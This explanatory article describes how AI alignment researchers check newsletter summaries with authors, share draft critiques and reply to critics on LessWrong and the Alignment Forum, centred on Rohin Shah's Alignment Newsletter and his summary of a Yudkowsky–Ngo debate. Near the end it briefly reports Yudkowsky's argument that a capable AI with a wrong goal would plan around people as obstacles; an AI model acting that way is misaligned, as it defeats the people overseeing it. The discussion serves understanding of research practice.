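# How alignment researchers check and correct accounts of their work: author-checked summaries, draft sharing and replies to critics

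## What can go wrong when someone else describes an author's research, and when can the author step in?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, publish much of their work as posts on two linked forums, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Newsletter editors then summarise this work, reviewers cover it in surveys of the field, and critics argue against it. Their descriptions are usually simpler than the original and sometimes wrong about what the author said.

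Three practices give the author a chance to correct such accounts. In an author check, a summariser shows the author the summary before publishing it. In draft sharing, the writer of a critique sends it to the people being criticised before publishing it. A critique here means a post whose main purpose is to argue against a piece of work, a research plan or an organisation. The right of reply is the opportunity to answer a critique, ideally when it comes out.

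### Two forums and one database

LessWrong is the older and more open of the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, founded it in 2009, and anyone may open an account. According to its FAQ, moderators review new users when they first post or comment and may reject what they write, and the software limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score for each user, called karma, which gives them certain privileges.

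The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 under the same team and is much harder to join. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment professionally is not enough. The two sites share a database, and every Alignment Forum post and comment is automatically copied to LessWrong. LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes them, so the same post can have more comments on LessWrong than on the Alignment Forum.

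A researcher who is not a member of the AI Alignment Forum can respond to a critique of her work there by commenting straight away on LessWrong, where the same critique appears. For her comment to appear on the Alignment Forum too, she has to wait for someone to promote it or submit it herself. According to the forum's notice to non-members, a submitted comment enters a review queue, and the moderators decide within three days and give at least a one-sentence explanation if they reject it. The comment appears on LessWrong whatever they decide. As a rule of thumb, the forum welcomes anything a person would raise at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab, so a factual correction from the researcher whose work is being discussed should easily qualify.

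Even three days may be a long time for a forum post. One user complained under LessWrong's FAQ that comments written after readership peaks get fewer readers, while early ones keep collecting votes and stay at the top.

When a member promotes a non-member's post to the Alignment Forum, the non-member keeps ownership of it and can respond directly to every comment on it. The FAQ contains no equivalent right for people whom a post is about, so a non-member criticised in someone else's post joins the same queue as everybody else.

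Replying on the Alignment Forum was harder before August 2021. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher complained of being unable to answer comments on a Forum post that carried their own name, a collection of 70 summaries of other people's papers. The researcher said the moderators had refused them membership after a long and opaque process.

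### Representation errors and disagreements

A representation error is a statement that attributes to an author a claim, emphasis or degree of confidence that the author did not express or does not hold. For example, an author might write, "If human overseers can check every step of a model's reasoning, this training method might stop the model from deceiving them." A summariser who reports that, according to the author, the method stops models from deceiving people has made a representation error. A critic might write that the author thinks the method might work if overseers can check every step, but that they can't, since models produce far more reasoning than anyone can read, and that the method is therefore useless. The critic may be quite wrong about overseers, but he has reported the author's view correctly and simply disagrees with her.

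Reading the author's post is enough to settle the summariser's mistake, but settling the disagreement with the critic requires evidence about models and the people who oversee them. The author is the best available source on what she meant, but she is only one informed party among others on whether her method works. Letting her remove an objection does not make the summary more accurate.

The definition tests a description against both what the author expressed and what she believes, and these can differ. If she wrote "will" but meant "might", a summariser who copies "will" reports her words accurately but not her view. A correction still helps readers who want to know her view, even though the mistake was hers. Less innocently, an author may respond to a good objection by claiming she never meant what she wrote. Her word is therefore strong evidence of what she thinks now, but weaker evidence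 of what she said in a post two years ago.

The summariser in the example made two of the most common errors in one sentence. He dropped a condition (the "if" clause about overseers) and overstated the author's confidence (by changing "might" to a flat assertion). Anyone who compares the two texts can catch both errors.

Wrong emphasis is harder to catch. Suppose the sentence about the training method comes near the end of a long post that mostly explains why overseers will probably fail to check every step. A summary that leads with the method and gives the doubts half a line may contain no false sentences, but readers will still think the author is optimistic.

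A summary can also misrepresent an author by describing her work in terms she doesn't use. The summariser might write that she "has a proposal for inner alignment", a term some researchers use for the problem of getting a trained model to adopt the goal it was trained on. If she avoids the term because she thinks it divides up the alignment problem badly, the summary wrongly implies that she accepts that framework. It is natural for a summariser to use the standard term, since readers know it and may not know hers.

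Claims merged from different texts are perhaps the most misleading, because each piece has a genuine source. In one post, the author argued that overseers with good tools could check every step. In another, years later, she proposed a training method and left the question of overseers open. A reader who combines the posts can come away with a confident argument that the method will work, which she never made. She may also have changed her mind about overseers between the two posts.

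A careful second reader will notice a missing condition without the author's help, but could easily miss a skewed emphasis or a term the author dislikes, and may not know that the author has dropped an old view. Asking the author should help most with these last three problems.

### Three points at which the author can step in

An author can first step in while a summary is still in draft. The summariser, who may edit a digest such as the Alignment Newsletter, sends the author the text, the author marks what is wrong, and the summariser decides what to change. Leaving the decision to the summariser usually does the author little harm, because the summariser has little reason to refuse a correction such as restoring a missing "if", which adds only one clause.

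When a critic shares a draft critique with the author, the critic keeps the final say over the text. More is at stake than when an author checks a summary, because a critic who has written three paragraphs on the assumption that the author claims her method works may have to discard them once she points out that she never claimed it. Seeing the draft also gives the author time to prepare a reply and publish it alongside the critique, which a summary check doesn't offer.

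After a critique is published, the author controls only her own reply. The critic might not correct the critique, and people who read it on the first day might never see her reply.

An author whose work is misdescribed on LessWrong should not count on the moderators to step in. In 2023 the site's team dealt with a long conflict between two prolific users, Duncan Sabien and Said Achmiz. Raemon (2023), a moderator, wrote in *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)* that Sabien wanted the site to correct mischaracterisations within about 24 hours. One reason to hurry is that a false account can spread and become the accepted one. Raemon agreed that strawmanning (attacking a distorted version of what someone said) is bad, but did not expect the team to intervene in most individual cases, and advised users to downvote strongly and leave one comment saying that the claim seems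 false.

Part of the reason was time, since Raemon was spending about 40 hours that week on this one dispute. Some of the commenters who answered Raemon had objections of principle as well. One called the question of whether something is a strawman "hopelessly muddled in practice", and argued that moderators who ruled on it would be ruling on matters of fact, where people should be free to be wrong. That seems too strong for a missing "if", which anybody can verify, and about right for a complaint over emphasis. Another user wanted firmer moderation, and sometimes stayed out of discussions for lack of confidence that anyone would resolve them if they went bad. The policy leaves the work of correction with the author, along with any readers who take her side. (Whether she owes critics an answer at all is a separate dispute.)

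### Who controls the thread under a critique

Her reply also has to survive in the comment section, and on LessWrong the person who wrote the post may have power over that. Habryka (2018), in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, announced in February 2018 that authors with enough karma could moderate the comments on their own posts. Under the current rules of LessWrong, a user needs more than 50 karma (originally 100) to do this on posts that stay in a personal blog section, and more than 2,000 on posts that the moderators have promoted to the front page. Such an author can:

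- delete a comment, with or without a public notice
- delete a whole thread without leaving a trace in the discussion
- ban a user from commenting on one post, or on all of the author's posts

The author must first choose a moderation style. The mildest covers only obvious spam and trolling, and the harshest, "Reign of Terror", covers anything the author finds annoying or counterproductive. The Alignment Forum shares nearly all its features with LessWrong and refers its users to LessWrong's FAQ on moderation.

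The purpose was to attract and keep good writers. Habryka wanted them to feel safe posting, and he did not want promotion to the front page to feel like a punishment in which they lost control of the discussion. In the comments he acknowledged that Yudkowsky's unwillingness to cross-post without the power to delete comments had been a big consideration. Achmiz objected at once to removals that nobody could see and asked for a public log of moderation actions, which the site later added.

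Another commenter on Habryka's announcement worried that authors would have to judge their critics when they are most likely to be biased, and would be tempted to silence the most effective ones. A moderator replied that a ban doesn't generally silence anyone, since the banned critic can write a separate post, where the criticism has a better chance of improving the record. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that a ban also discourages other critics and makes the remaining criticism harder to find.

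Both of them had in mind an author under attack from commenters. But when the post is itself a critique, the critic has the moderation tools and can delete a comment in which the criticized researcher replies. LessWrong's FAQ lists no exemption for people the post discusses.

Something close to this happened in the Sabien–Achmiz conflict. According to the moderators' timeline in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023), Sabien apparently banned Achmiz from his posts and later published *Killing Socrates*, an essay about a pattern of commenting. The essay alluded to Achmiz without naming him, but other commenters named him and argued about whether he was good or bad for LessWrong, in a thread where he could not reply. Raemon thought Sabien could moderate his own posts however he liked, except for posts that actively push norms for the whole site. A critique of somebody's research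 plan would not fall under that exception. The quarrel was about manners on the forum and had little to do with alignment research, so it is evidence of what the rule allows but not of how often critics of research use it this way.

A researcher in that position still has her text, because the site sends the writer of a deleted comment a private copy. She can publish it as her own post on LessWrong, and if she is not an Alignment Forum member, she can submit it there and wait for the moderators' decision. But her reply will no longer appear directly beneath the critique. In the discussion under Habryka's announcement, Ben Pace, a moderator, suggested that the site could fix this by displaying response posts on the page of the post they answer, above the comments. He said he would be much more comfortable with authors blocking commenters if it did.

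## How do newsletter and review writers check summaries with authors?

An author who corrects a summary before it comes out doesn't have to worry about review queues or who controls the comments. The best documented case of a summariser offering authors this chance is the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in April 2018 as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He read new papers and posts, summarised the ones he thought alignment researchers should know about, and often added his own opinion. He emailed each issue to subscribers, usually weekly, and cross-posted it to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

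Shah at first only wanted to help researchers decide what to read. A year later, in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) wrote that he wanted his longer summaries to tell people enough that they could skip the original unless they wanted a deep dive. He also kept all the summaries in a public spreadsheet and recommended searching it whenever a new paper looked interesting. A mistake in a summary could therefore mislead people long after the issue was sent.

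By 2021 Shah had been writing fewer summaries of the kind he called "advertisements" and more of the kind he called "explanations". Advertisements gave the problem and the results, so that readers could decide whether to open the paper. Explanations also taught the main insights, so that readers could skip the paper. Readers may be less likely to discover a mistake in a good explanation, because they have no need to open the paper.

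The subscriber figures suggest that most readers did stop at the summary.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share opening a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Share clicking a link | 10–15% | about 4% |

In 2021, about 950 people opened a typical issue and roughly 100 of them followed a link. Some of the rest had presumably already read the originals. But when Shah surveyed his readers that spring, the most common reason they gave for valuing the newsletter was that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum. Only 66 people responded, and researchers in the field were more likely to respond than other readers. Still, researchers' beliefs about an author's work matter most to the author, and many researchers were getting those beliefs from Shah.

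### What Shah put in the summary and what he put in the opinion

A couple of survey respondents asked Shah to clarify his editorial policy. He did so about a month later, adding that he was describing his current habits and not committing to them.

The policy separates summary from opinion. In the summary, Shah wrote only things that the authors would agree with. In the opinion, he wrote what he believed, whether or not the authors agreed. If he thought an author's claim was wrong, he usually left it out of the summary, but he included it if it was a central point of the article. He then typically explained his disagreement in the opinion, unless he had already done so in an earlier issue or the explanation would have been very long.

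The same issue contains a good example of the exception. In *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues studied why a robot trained on one task can fail to learn a related one. Suppose a robot has learned to pass a person on the right, and its designers want it to pass on the left. If its path can change only a little at a time, some of the paths in between go straight through the person. Further training changes the parameters of the robot's neural network in small steps. If each step also changes the path only slightly, the robot has to go through a stage where it crashes and scores terribly, so training will probably get stuck.

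Shah reported this argument in the summary without objecting to it, then questioned the step from parameters to paths in his opinion. He found the step plausible for small networks but expected it to become less true of larger ones. A large network, he thought, might represent both routes and then choose between them, so a small change could flip the choice. The paper's argument makes no sense without the step he doubted, so a summary that left it out would have been useless. Shah kept his doubts in the opinion so that readers would not attribute them to the paper's authors.

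Separating the summary from the opinion also makes an author check easier, since the author only has to decide whether the summary describes her view. Shah let authors comment on the opinion as well. This is reasonable, since an opinion can misrepresent an author by arguing against something she never claimed. But it also lets her talk the summariser out of a fair objection, so he has to defer to her more about what she claimed than about whether his objection is right.

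The check happens automatically when the newsletter writer also co-wrote the paper. The same issue includes Shah's summary of *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, which he wrote with David Lindner and others. Such a summary is unlikely to misstate what the authors meant, but Shah printed no opinion with this one. Two years earlier, he had written that the newsletter lacked a fresh perspective on his own posts and that he saw no easy solution.

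### Would an author notice what the summariser left out?

Leaving out claims that the summariser thinks are wrong can make the author seem to agree with the summariser more than she does.

Suppose the author from the earlier example adds that companies will adopt her training method voluntarily because it is cheap. A summariser who follows Shah's policy thinks this is naive but a side point, so he drops it. He sends her the draft, and she agrees with every sentence. She will probably ask him to put the claim back if she cares a lot about adoption, but she may be happy to leave it out if she has begun to doubt it. In both cases, a reader who works on AI policy would want to know that she made the claim, and might trust her other predictions less because of it.

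So an author check should catch this kind of omission only some of the time, and it works worst when the author benefits from the omission. A summariser could help by adding a couple of lines to his email listing the claims he left out because he disagreed with them. An author who reads "I dropped your point about adoption" can decide whether she minds without having to notice the gap herself.

Shah's policy can still be defended, because a summary of a few paragraphs has to omit most of a paper, and readers gain little from learning a minor claim that is false. But Shah was judging both whether the claim was false and whether it was minor, and it is easy to regard a claim as minor when one already thinks it is wrong.

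In 2021 Shah wrote that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and that he was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of the field. He thought other researchers would have picked quite a different set, and he told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. If a summariser chooses articles that fit his views and then removes the minor claims that don't, over many issues the field will seem to agree with him more than it does, even if every author approves the summary of her own paper. Researchers whose papers he leaves out never see a draft.

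### Why it helps to ask before sending

In the 2019 retrospective, Shah complained about a "striking lack of comments or feedback". Apart from those by one colleague at CHAI, he got comments on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. The early issues seem to have drawn even fewer. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the LessWrong index of issues, shows three comments on the first issue and none on the next seven.

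He wrote that he knew of very few mistakes in how he had run the newsletter, and that the main reason was probably that he got so little feedback. He also considered whether nobody objected because he was getting things right, since people on the internet usually enjoy pointing out mistakes, but he didn't put much weight on this explanation.

One reader offered a better explanation in the comments. Email subscribers would never see a correction posted on the forum, and forum readers who saw it might not care about that paper. Shah also avoided strong negative opinions, so correcting him was rarely urgent. The reader said they would have been more inclined to comment if they could correct something before it was emailed to subscribers, and suggested that Shah publish his summaries of the most important papers as separate forum posts. Shah replied that the point about corrections made sense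 and that he would think about how to do it.

The reader was right about email, which a writer can't edit after sending. If he corrects a forum post, people who arrive later will read the corrected version. He can print a correction to an email in the next issue, but some of the people who read the mistake won't open that one. The paper's author may not find out about the mistake either. Many of the papers in the newsletter came from academics who may never have looked at the Alignment Forum and couldn't have commented there directly if they had.

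By 2021 Shah often gave authors a chance to comment on a draft. He took particular care to do this for conversations, which he found much harder to summarise than papers or posts. In November 2021 he emailed Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo to check that he hadn't misrepresented a debate between them. He wrote that authors were usually happy overall but might have "some fairly specific nitpicks".

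That is encouraging, but it is Shah's own impression, with no count of how many authors he asked or how many replied. It is also unclear how much the nitpicks mattered, because an edit as small as changing "will" to "might" could correct the most important claim in a summary.

Shah has objected to other people's summaries over small differences in wording that change the meaning. In one discussion, a writer had linked to several texts, some of them by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as defences of speeding up AI progress now to prevent "capabilities overhangs", which are build-ups of unused potential that could later produce a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Shah went back to Christiano's texts and found him saying that accelerating AI progress is generally bad. A second wording was that the benefits of preventing overhangs could largely offset the harms of faster progress.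 This was closer, but Shah still thought "offset" was wrong, though he agreed that this was a nitpick. On his reading, Christiano was assessing certain kinds of safety research that speed up AI progress as a side effect. Shah took him to mean that this side effect does less harm than people might assume, because it also reduces the overhang, but that it is still harmful, so the research needs some other benefit to be worth doing.

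Someone who read only the first version would have thought that Christiano wanted faster AI progress, while someone who read only the second might have thought he was roughly indifferent to it. Shah first called the summary "wildly inaccurate", then settled on "misleading" after the writer defended it. He and the writer had the same texts and still disagreed about how bad the error was, so emailing Christiano would probably have been quicker than debating it.

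A co-author can spot a misleading word that a reader checking a summary against the paper might well miss. Shah once commented on a blog post that he had not written, about a paper he had co-authored, and said he would have deleted the word "emergent" from one passage. Researchers use "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly much more widely, but the paper covered a far wider range of dangers. He suspected that the post's writers had only meant that misalignment emerges from mistakes in supervision.

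An author check can miss errors about other people whose views appear in a summary. One issue of the newsletter covered a researcher who put the chance at about 10 percent that AI safety is as hard as "(a caricature of) MIRI" suggests, meaning that any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. A reader asked in the comments how accurate it was to say that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes a mathematical solution is the only one. The researcher could have confirmed that the summary gave his own view correctly, but somebody would have had to ask MIRI about its view. Readers could tell from the word "caricature" that they shouldn't take the description literally, but not what the institute really thought.

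### Why talking to authors improved Shah's opinion of their work

Shah also talked to authors because he thought his criticisms were often too strong or based on a misunderstanding. In 2019 he estimated that if he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, there was about a 90 percent chance that his opinion would improve after he talked to the people behind it. He thought this would be true of any summariser, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down. In 2021 he said that his opinion of papers he felt lukewarm about also almost always went up after he talked to their authors.

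This is weaker evidence for author checks than it looks. Some of the improvement presumably came from clearing up misunderstandings, which is the purpose of a check. Some probably came from good arguments that weren't in the paper, which improve the opinion without showing that the summary was wrong. Some may also have come from the influence of talking for an hour with a likeable person who believes in the work. Shah said opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because people who write papers are biased in favour of them and readers need to hear from a researcher who wasn't involved.

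There is also something odd about expecting one's opinion to rise. If Shah's ratings were well calibrated, the rises and falls should cancel out on average. Say that a conversation raises his rating by one point nine times out of ten. For the average change to be zero, the tenth conversation has to lower it by nine points:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

His first impressions were probably too harsh, which would mean he should have rated the papers somewhat higher before he talked to anyone, though the occasional conversation may really have been that disappointing.

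His policy on criticism partly achieved this. From the beginning he avoided strong critiques of particular research in the public newsletter, because he expected many of them to be wrong and didn't want to alienate people. He also worried about information cascades, in which everyone comes to believe something because everyone else seems to. Much of the field read the newsletter, and he expected that if he attacked a view he disagreed with, he would attack a strawman of it. When he did write a strong critique, he put it in a private version of the newsletter for CHAI and removed it from the public one.

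This policy protected authors from hasty public criticism, but Shah acknowledged that leaving out some of what he believed made him more likely to give readers wrong impressions. Subscribers who read a mild opinion couldn't tell whether he had stronger views that he had shared elsewhere. Under the policy, some of his harshest criticism went to people who worked near him, so authors outside CHAI couldn't answer it. He said he also raised stronger disagreements in other places, including emails, conversations and the Alignment Forum, so some authors will have heard from him directly.

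### More summaries and more authors to ask

Checking summaries with authors takes time, and the newsletter was already a lot of work. In 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five from his two contributors at the time, Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. He didn't regard the weekly schedule as an obligation, and had let it slip by more than a week that spring. That flexibility is useful when waiting for authors to reply, because an editor with a fixed deadline has to decide what to do about those who haven't.

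He then recruited more help. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all with the option of being paid, and had standardised its processes and norms. The announcement doesn't mention showing summaries to authors. By April 2021 over half of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah was producing most of the content again.

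Before he expanded the team, Shah considered letting anybody contribute summaries while he wrote the opinions, since fixing a summary might be easier than writing one. This is probably true of a badly written summary. But an editor has to read the paper to find out whether a well-written summary is accurate, so he saves much less time. The author already knows what is in the paper and can check the summary in minutes.

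Checking summaries takes more work for someone reviewing the whole field. A reviewer who describes 80 research agendas in a paragraph each has to write to 80 groups of people. Each group needs only a few minutes, but the reviewer has to find the right person, send the right paragraph, follow up with those who don't answer, and reconcile replies from colleagues who disagree about what their agenda is. Some people will never answer, which may only mean that they were busy. A short paragraph also has less room for conditions and doubts, so the summaries in a broad review may need checking more than those in a newsletter.

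The obvious remedy is to tell readers which entries the authors have checked. In the issue where he set out his policy, Shah named the summariser of every entry, so readers knew who was responsible for any mistakes, but he didn't show whether the author had seen it. He asked authors "often", not always, so a reader who found one of his summaries in the spreadsheet couldn't tell whether the author had checked it. A word or two beside each entry would have been enough. In a review, such a note would let the writer publish on time without implying that everybody had approved.

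Another way to save time is to leave the checking to readers. As an experiment, an account called gpt4 summaries posted summaries by the language model GPT-4 under forum posts and asked people to vote on whether each one was correct. This requires no emails, but the checking happens after the summary is published, and the author's vote is only one among many.

The newsletter kept gaining subscribers and had over 2,600 in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. The newsletter seems to have stopped soon afterwards. The latest episode of its audio version, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is issue 173, from July 2022.

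## What do authors change when they see a summary first?

In most author checks, the corrections stay in private emails that readers never see. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) is an exception. It includes Shah's draft summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo, along with the emails in which both of them asked for changes. This is only one case, and Yudkowsky seems more particular than most people about how others describe his views, so a typical check probably produces fewer objections.

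In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated over text chat how hard it will be to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years before many others could build one that destroys the world. In that time, somebody would have to use an AGI to prevent this, which he calls a "pivotal act". He argued that an AI able to plan something so ambitious must be good at foreseeing obstacles and getting around them, and that if it had the wrong goal, the obstacles would include people.

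Ngo hoped that AI could make a breakthrough in alignment research before it became very "agentic", by which he meant pursuing large-scale goals over long periods. Yudkowsky thought that an AI capable of such a breakthrough would already be extremely dangerous, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

Shah emailed his draft to both authors on 6 November, and both replied within about three hours. They raised eight objections in total. Two days later he suggested new wording. The final text is in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), released about eleven weeks after the draft, though nothing in the emails indicates that the check caused the delay.

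| Draft | Objection | Suggested replacement | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky: he tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | Yudkowsky: "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo" | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed" | Yudkowsky: these aren't the concepts he thinks in (his "ontology"), and the clause ignores other solutions | Yudkowsky: expect catastrophe "by default" | Yudkowsky's wording |
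| It is "plausible" but unlikely that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people | Yudkowsky: it isn't plausible, because the work itself is dangerously powerful | Shah: AI that helps enough to matter is "almost certainly already dangerous" | Shah's new wording, very slightly changed |
| An AI that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one" | Yudkowsky: it's no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world | None | Deleted |
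| A plan can be dangerous "even if there was no 'agent' that specifically wanted the goal" | Yudkowsky: this seems confused, and he would never put it that way | None | Deleted |
| Ngo's hopes for "narrow AI" | Ngo: he meant any AI below a world-destroying level, including some AGIs | Ngo: systems that are "less general or less agentic" | Systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" |
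| Narrow AI can't destroy the world, because people won't carry out the plans that would | Ngo: plenty of people would | None | Deleted |
| AI whose plans aim at "properties of the plans" and not at real-world outcomes | Ngo gave no reason | Ngo: plans with properties "that aren't just about outcomes in the world" | Ngo's wording |

Shah acted on all eight. If an author suggested wording, Shah published it or something very close to it, and if nobody did, he deleted the passage.

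### Emphasis, vocabulary, confidence and substance

Yudkowsky objected to "main argument" because, he said, he would have stressed other points if someone else had been asking the questions. On the day of Shah's email, he put a note at the top of the debate transcript asking people not to call any of his points the main or key one. He suggested substitutes such as "Eliezer replied that...", because these report what a reader saw, whereas calling a point "main" means guessing what he thinks.

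That request is reasonable, but readers also want to know how much a person's view depends on an argument. Shah asked Yudkowsky whether refuting this argument would change his overall view a lot, or hardly at all because he had several others. The published emails contain no answer, so Shah fell back on the neutral wording. He also added a line saying that other people had summarised the debate with different emphases. But he still introduced Yudkowsky as a well-known pessimist at the start and went straight on to the argument, so many readers will have taken it as the reason for his pessimism.

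Both authors may have missed a bigger problem with the summary's emphasis. Shah gave one bracketed sentence to Ngo's hope that people would coordinate not to use dangerous AI, adding that the debate hadn't discussed this much. Ngo didn't object. Shah and Yudkowsky record that six days later Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it is to coordinate. Ngo may have been thinking of later conversations as well as the one Shah summarised. If he meant only that one, he didn't notice that the summary gave almost no space to the arguments that did most to change his mind.

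Ngo's objection to the term "narrow AI" also changed the claim. The term usually means AI built for one kind of task, such as playing chess. Ngo meant any AI below a world-destroying level, including "oracle" AGIs, which only answer questions. A reader of the draft would have thought he was relying on specialised tools, when he was making a bolder claim about fairly general systems.

Yudkowsky also objected to the clause about constraining goals for two reasons. He doesn't think in those terms, and the clause allowed only one solution. If a doctor says that an epidemic will kill thousands "unless we find a vaccine", she implies that quarantine won't work, which she may not believe. The phrase "by default" doesn't rule out any solution, so this correction would have been worth making even if Yudkowsky had been happy with the vocabulary.

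Two objections were about confidence, including the one about "plausible" discussed below. The other was to Shah's statement that Yudkowsky thought an AI that only states plans, and leaves people to carry them out, might be a small improvement. Yudkowsky replied that if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, the improvement wouldn't be significant, and if they were too weak to have large effects, the AI would be as useless as a rock. Shah cut the sentence, so his readers don't learn how much safety Yudkowsky thinks this would add. The next day Nate Soares of MIRI, who had moderated the debate, told Shah that such a restriction does "very little (not nothing, but very little)", which is close to the sentence Shah cut, though Soares was giving his own view.

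Shah's most serious mistake in the draft was writing that narrow AI couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out the necessary plans. He began the sentence with "We might say", so he was probably trying to clarify Ngo's position. But the sentence attributed to Ngo a faith in human caution that he doesn't have.

Ngo's final edit was smaller, but adding the word "just" changed his proposal. In the draft, he was proposing AI that cares about the properties of its plans and not about outcomes in the world, while in the published version the AI can care about both. For example, it might want its plan to cure a disease and also want people to be able to stop the plan halfway. An AI indifferent to outcomes would presumably be much less useful, so the draft made his idea easier to dismiss.

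### Should a check restore what the author wrote or what he means now?

In his reply, Shah supported the word "plausible" by quoting Yudkowsky, who had written that something like Ngo's idea was "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Shah then conceded that he had probably missed the point, which was that it would still take a miracle, though a more likely one than the others.

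He based the new sentence on Yudkowsky's email, although he could have corrected the draft from the transcript alone by writing that Yudkowsky considered this one of the more plausible miracles. Using the email changed the reason as well as the level of confidence. In the draft, Yudkowsky doubted that narrow AI would ever become good enough at alignment research, but in the published version he thinks that any AI good enough to make a difference will almost certainly be dangerous. If a company announced that its AI had begun making real progress on alignment, a reader of the draft would think Yudkowsky had been too gloomy, while a reader of the published version would expect him to be alarmed.

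Summarisers have good reason to stick to what an author wrote. Shah was summarising a particular debate, and readers can check a summary against the transcript but not against Yudkowsky's thoughts. Ngo was answering what Yudkowsky said in September, so his replies may look weaker than they were if a summariser substitutes a better argument from November. Some authors would also use a chance to revise the summary to disown an embarrassing claim, although there is no sign that Yudkowsky did.

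The new wording also omits a useful point from the original, that Yudkowsky ranked this idea near the top. Researchers who think every plan needs a miracle still have to choose which one to pursue, and the ranking could help them. Yudkowsky never retracted it, and it is compatible with the idea being almost certain to fail, since the alternatives could be even less likely to work.

However, most people read a summary to find out what the author thinks, and words typed quickly in a live chat are a poor guide to that. In the same debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky imagined a world where a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem would somehow save everyone. Yudkowsky said that building a shallow AI to find the proof would then be a "plausible though not certain road". In his next message he denied that this had much in common with getting AI to help solve alignment. A summariser searching a long transcript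 for his confidence level could easily attach "plausible" to the wrong scenario, and Yudkowsky is the person most likely to notice the mistake.

Shah's usual practice of including in summaries only what authors would agree with also favours what an author means now. Yudkowsky's note on the transcript favours the original words, since he asked people to report what he replied and not to guess at what he thinks. By that standard, the line about miracles is better material than his later explanations.

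Shah could have avoided the choice here by writing that Yudkowsky called the idea one of the more plausible miracles, but expects any AI capable of it to be dangerous already. Yudkowsky had made both points in September, so this summary would have matched both the debate and the email. When an author's explanation does contradict the text, a summariser can print both with their dates, so that readers can see whether the author was misunderstood or has changed his mind.

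### What happens when two authors check one summary?

Yudkowsky wrote that the first point in Shah's account of Ngo's position was "just not plausible". Ngo asked whether he meant that the position was wrong or that Shah had described it badly. Yudkowsky said he meant that the position was wrong, and that he wouldn't presume to say whether Ngo actually held it. If Ngo hadn't asked, Shah could have mistaken the disagreement for a correction and rewritten Ngo's half of the summary to suit Yudkowsky.

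Yudkowsky was sensible not to vouch for Ngo's view. When Ngo asked him to summarise it during the debate, he answered, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." In a later public exchange he suggested that Ngo wanted his theory to make bold predictions because Ngo had grown up believing that respectable theories do. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions so that he could tell clear concepts from evocative metaphors. Even debate opponents who have read each other closely are poor judges of whether a summary is fair to the other side.

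So each author should correct his own half of the summary, but the two halves depend on each other. Yudkowsky sent his comments before Ngo corrected anything, so he was working from Shah's first version of Ngo's ideas. This turned out well for Ngo's first point. In the published text, Ngo hopes that AI below a world-destroying level could do better alignment research, and Yudkowsky answers that AI good enough to matter would almost certainly be dangerous. They disagree about the same question, and more clearly than in the draft.

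Ngo added "just" to his fourth point, but Shah left Yudkowsky's answer as it was, so the two fit less closely. Yudkowsky grants that such systems are possible but says they are hard to build, because they tend to weaken the kind of planning that gets results. This is a strong reply to a proposal for AI that doesn't aim at outcomes at all, but it is less clearly right about AI that aims at outcomes and something else too. Yudkowsky might well have given the same answer to the revised point, but the published emails include no message in which Shah showed it to him.

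To deal with this, a summariser could collect both sets of corrections, revise the text, and then send each author the claims and replies that had changed. For this summary, each author would have received a few sentences.

### How the check turned into another debate

Shah had sent his planned opinion along with the summary. In it he wished the debate had focused more on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research, which he thought was a major crux (a point the wider disagreement depends on). Yudkowsky responded later that day by asking Shah what such an AI would concretely do.

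His general theory was that people are optimistic because they talk about "an AGI that just helps humans" without specifying how. When someone asks whether it would be powerful enough, they imagine it designing protein factories, and when someone asks whether it would be safe, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. Since they never describe a specific system, they never have to show that the same system could be both powerful enough and safe.

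Shah didn't accept that this explained his own optimism, and said that he found stories about disaster just as short of detail. But he gave three examples of what he had in mind:

- an AI assistant that examines another AI's neural network and gives its parts names that people can understand
- an assistant that rewrites the network as readable computer code
- an assistant that searches for situations in which the other AI would misbehave, so that its developers can test it or train it on them

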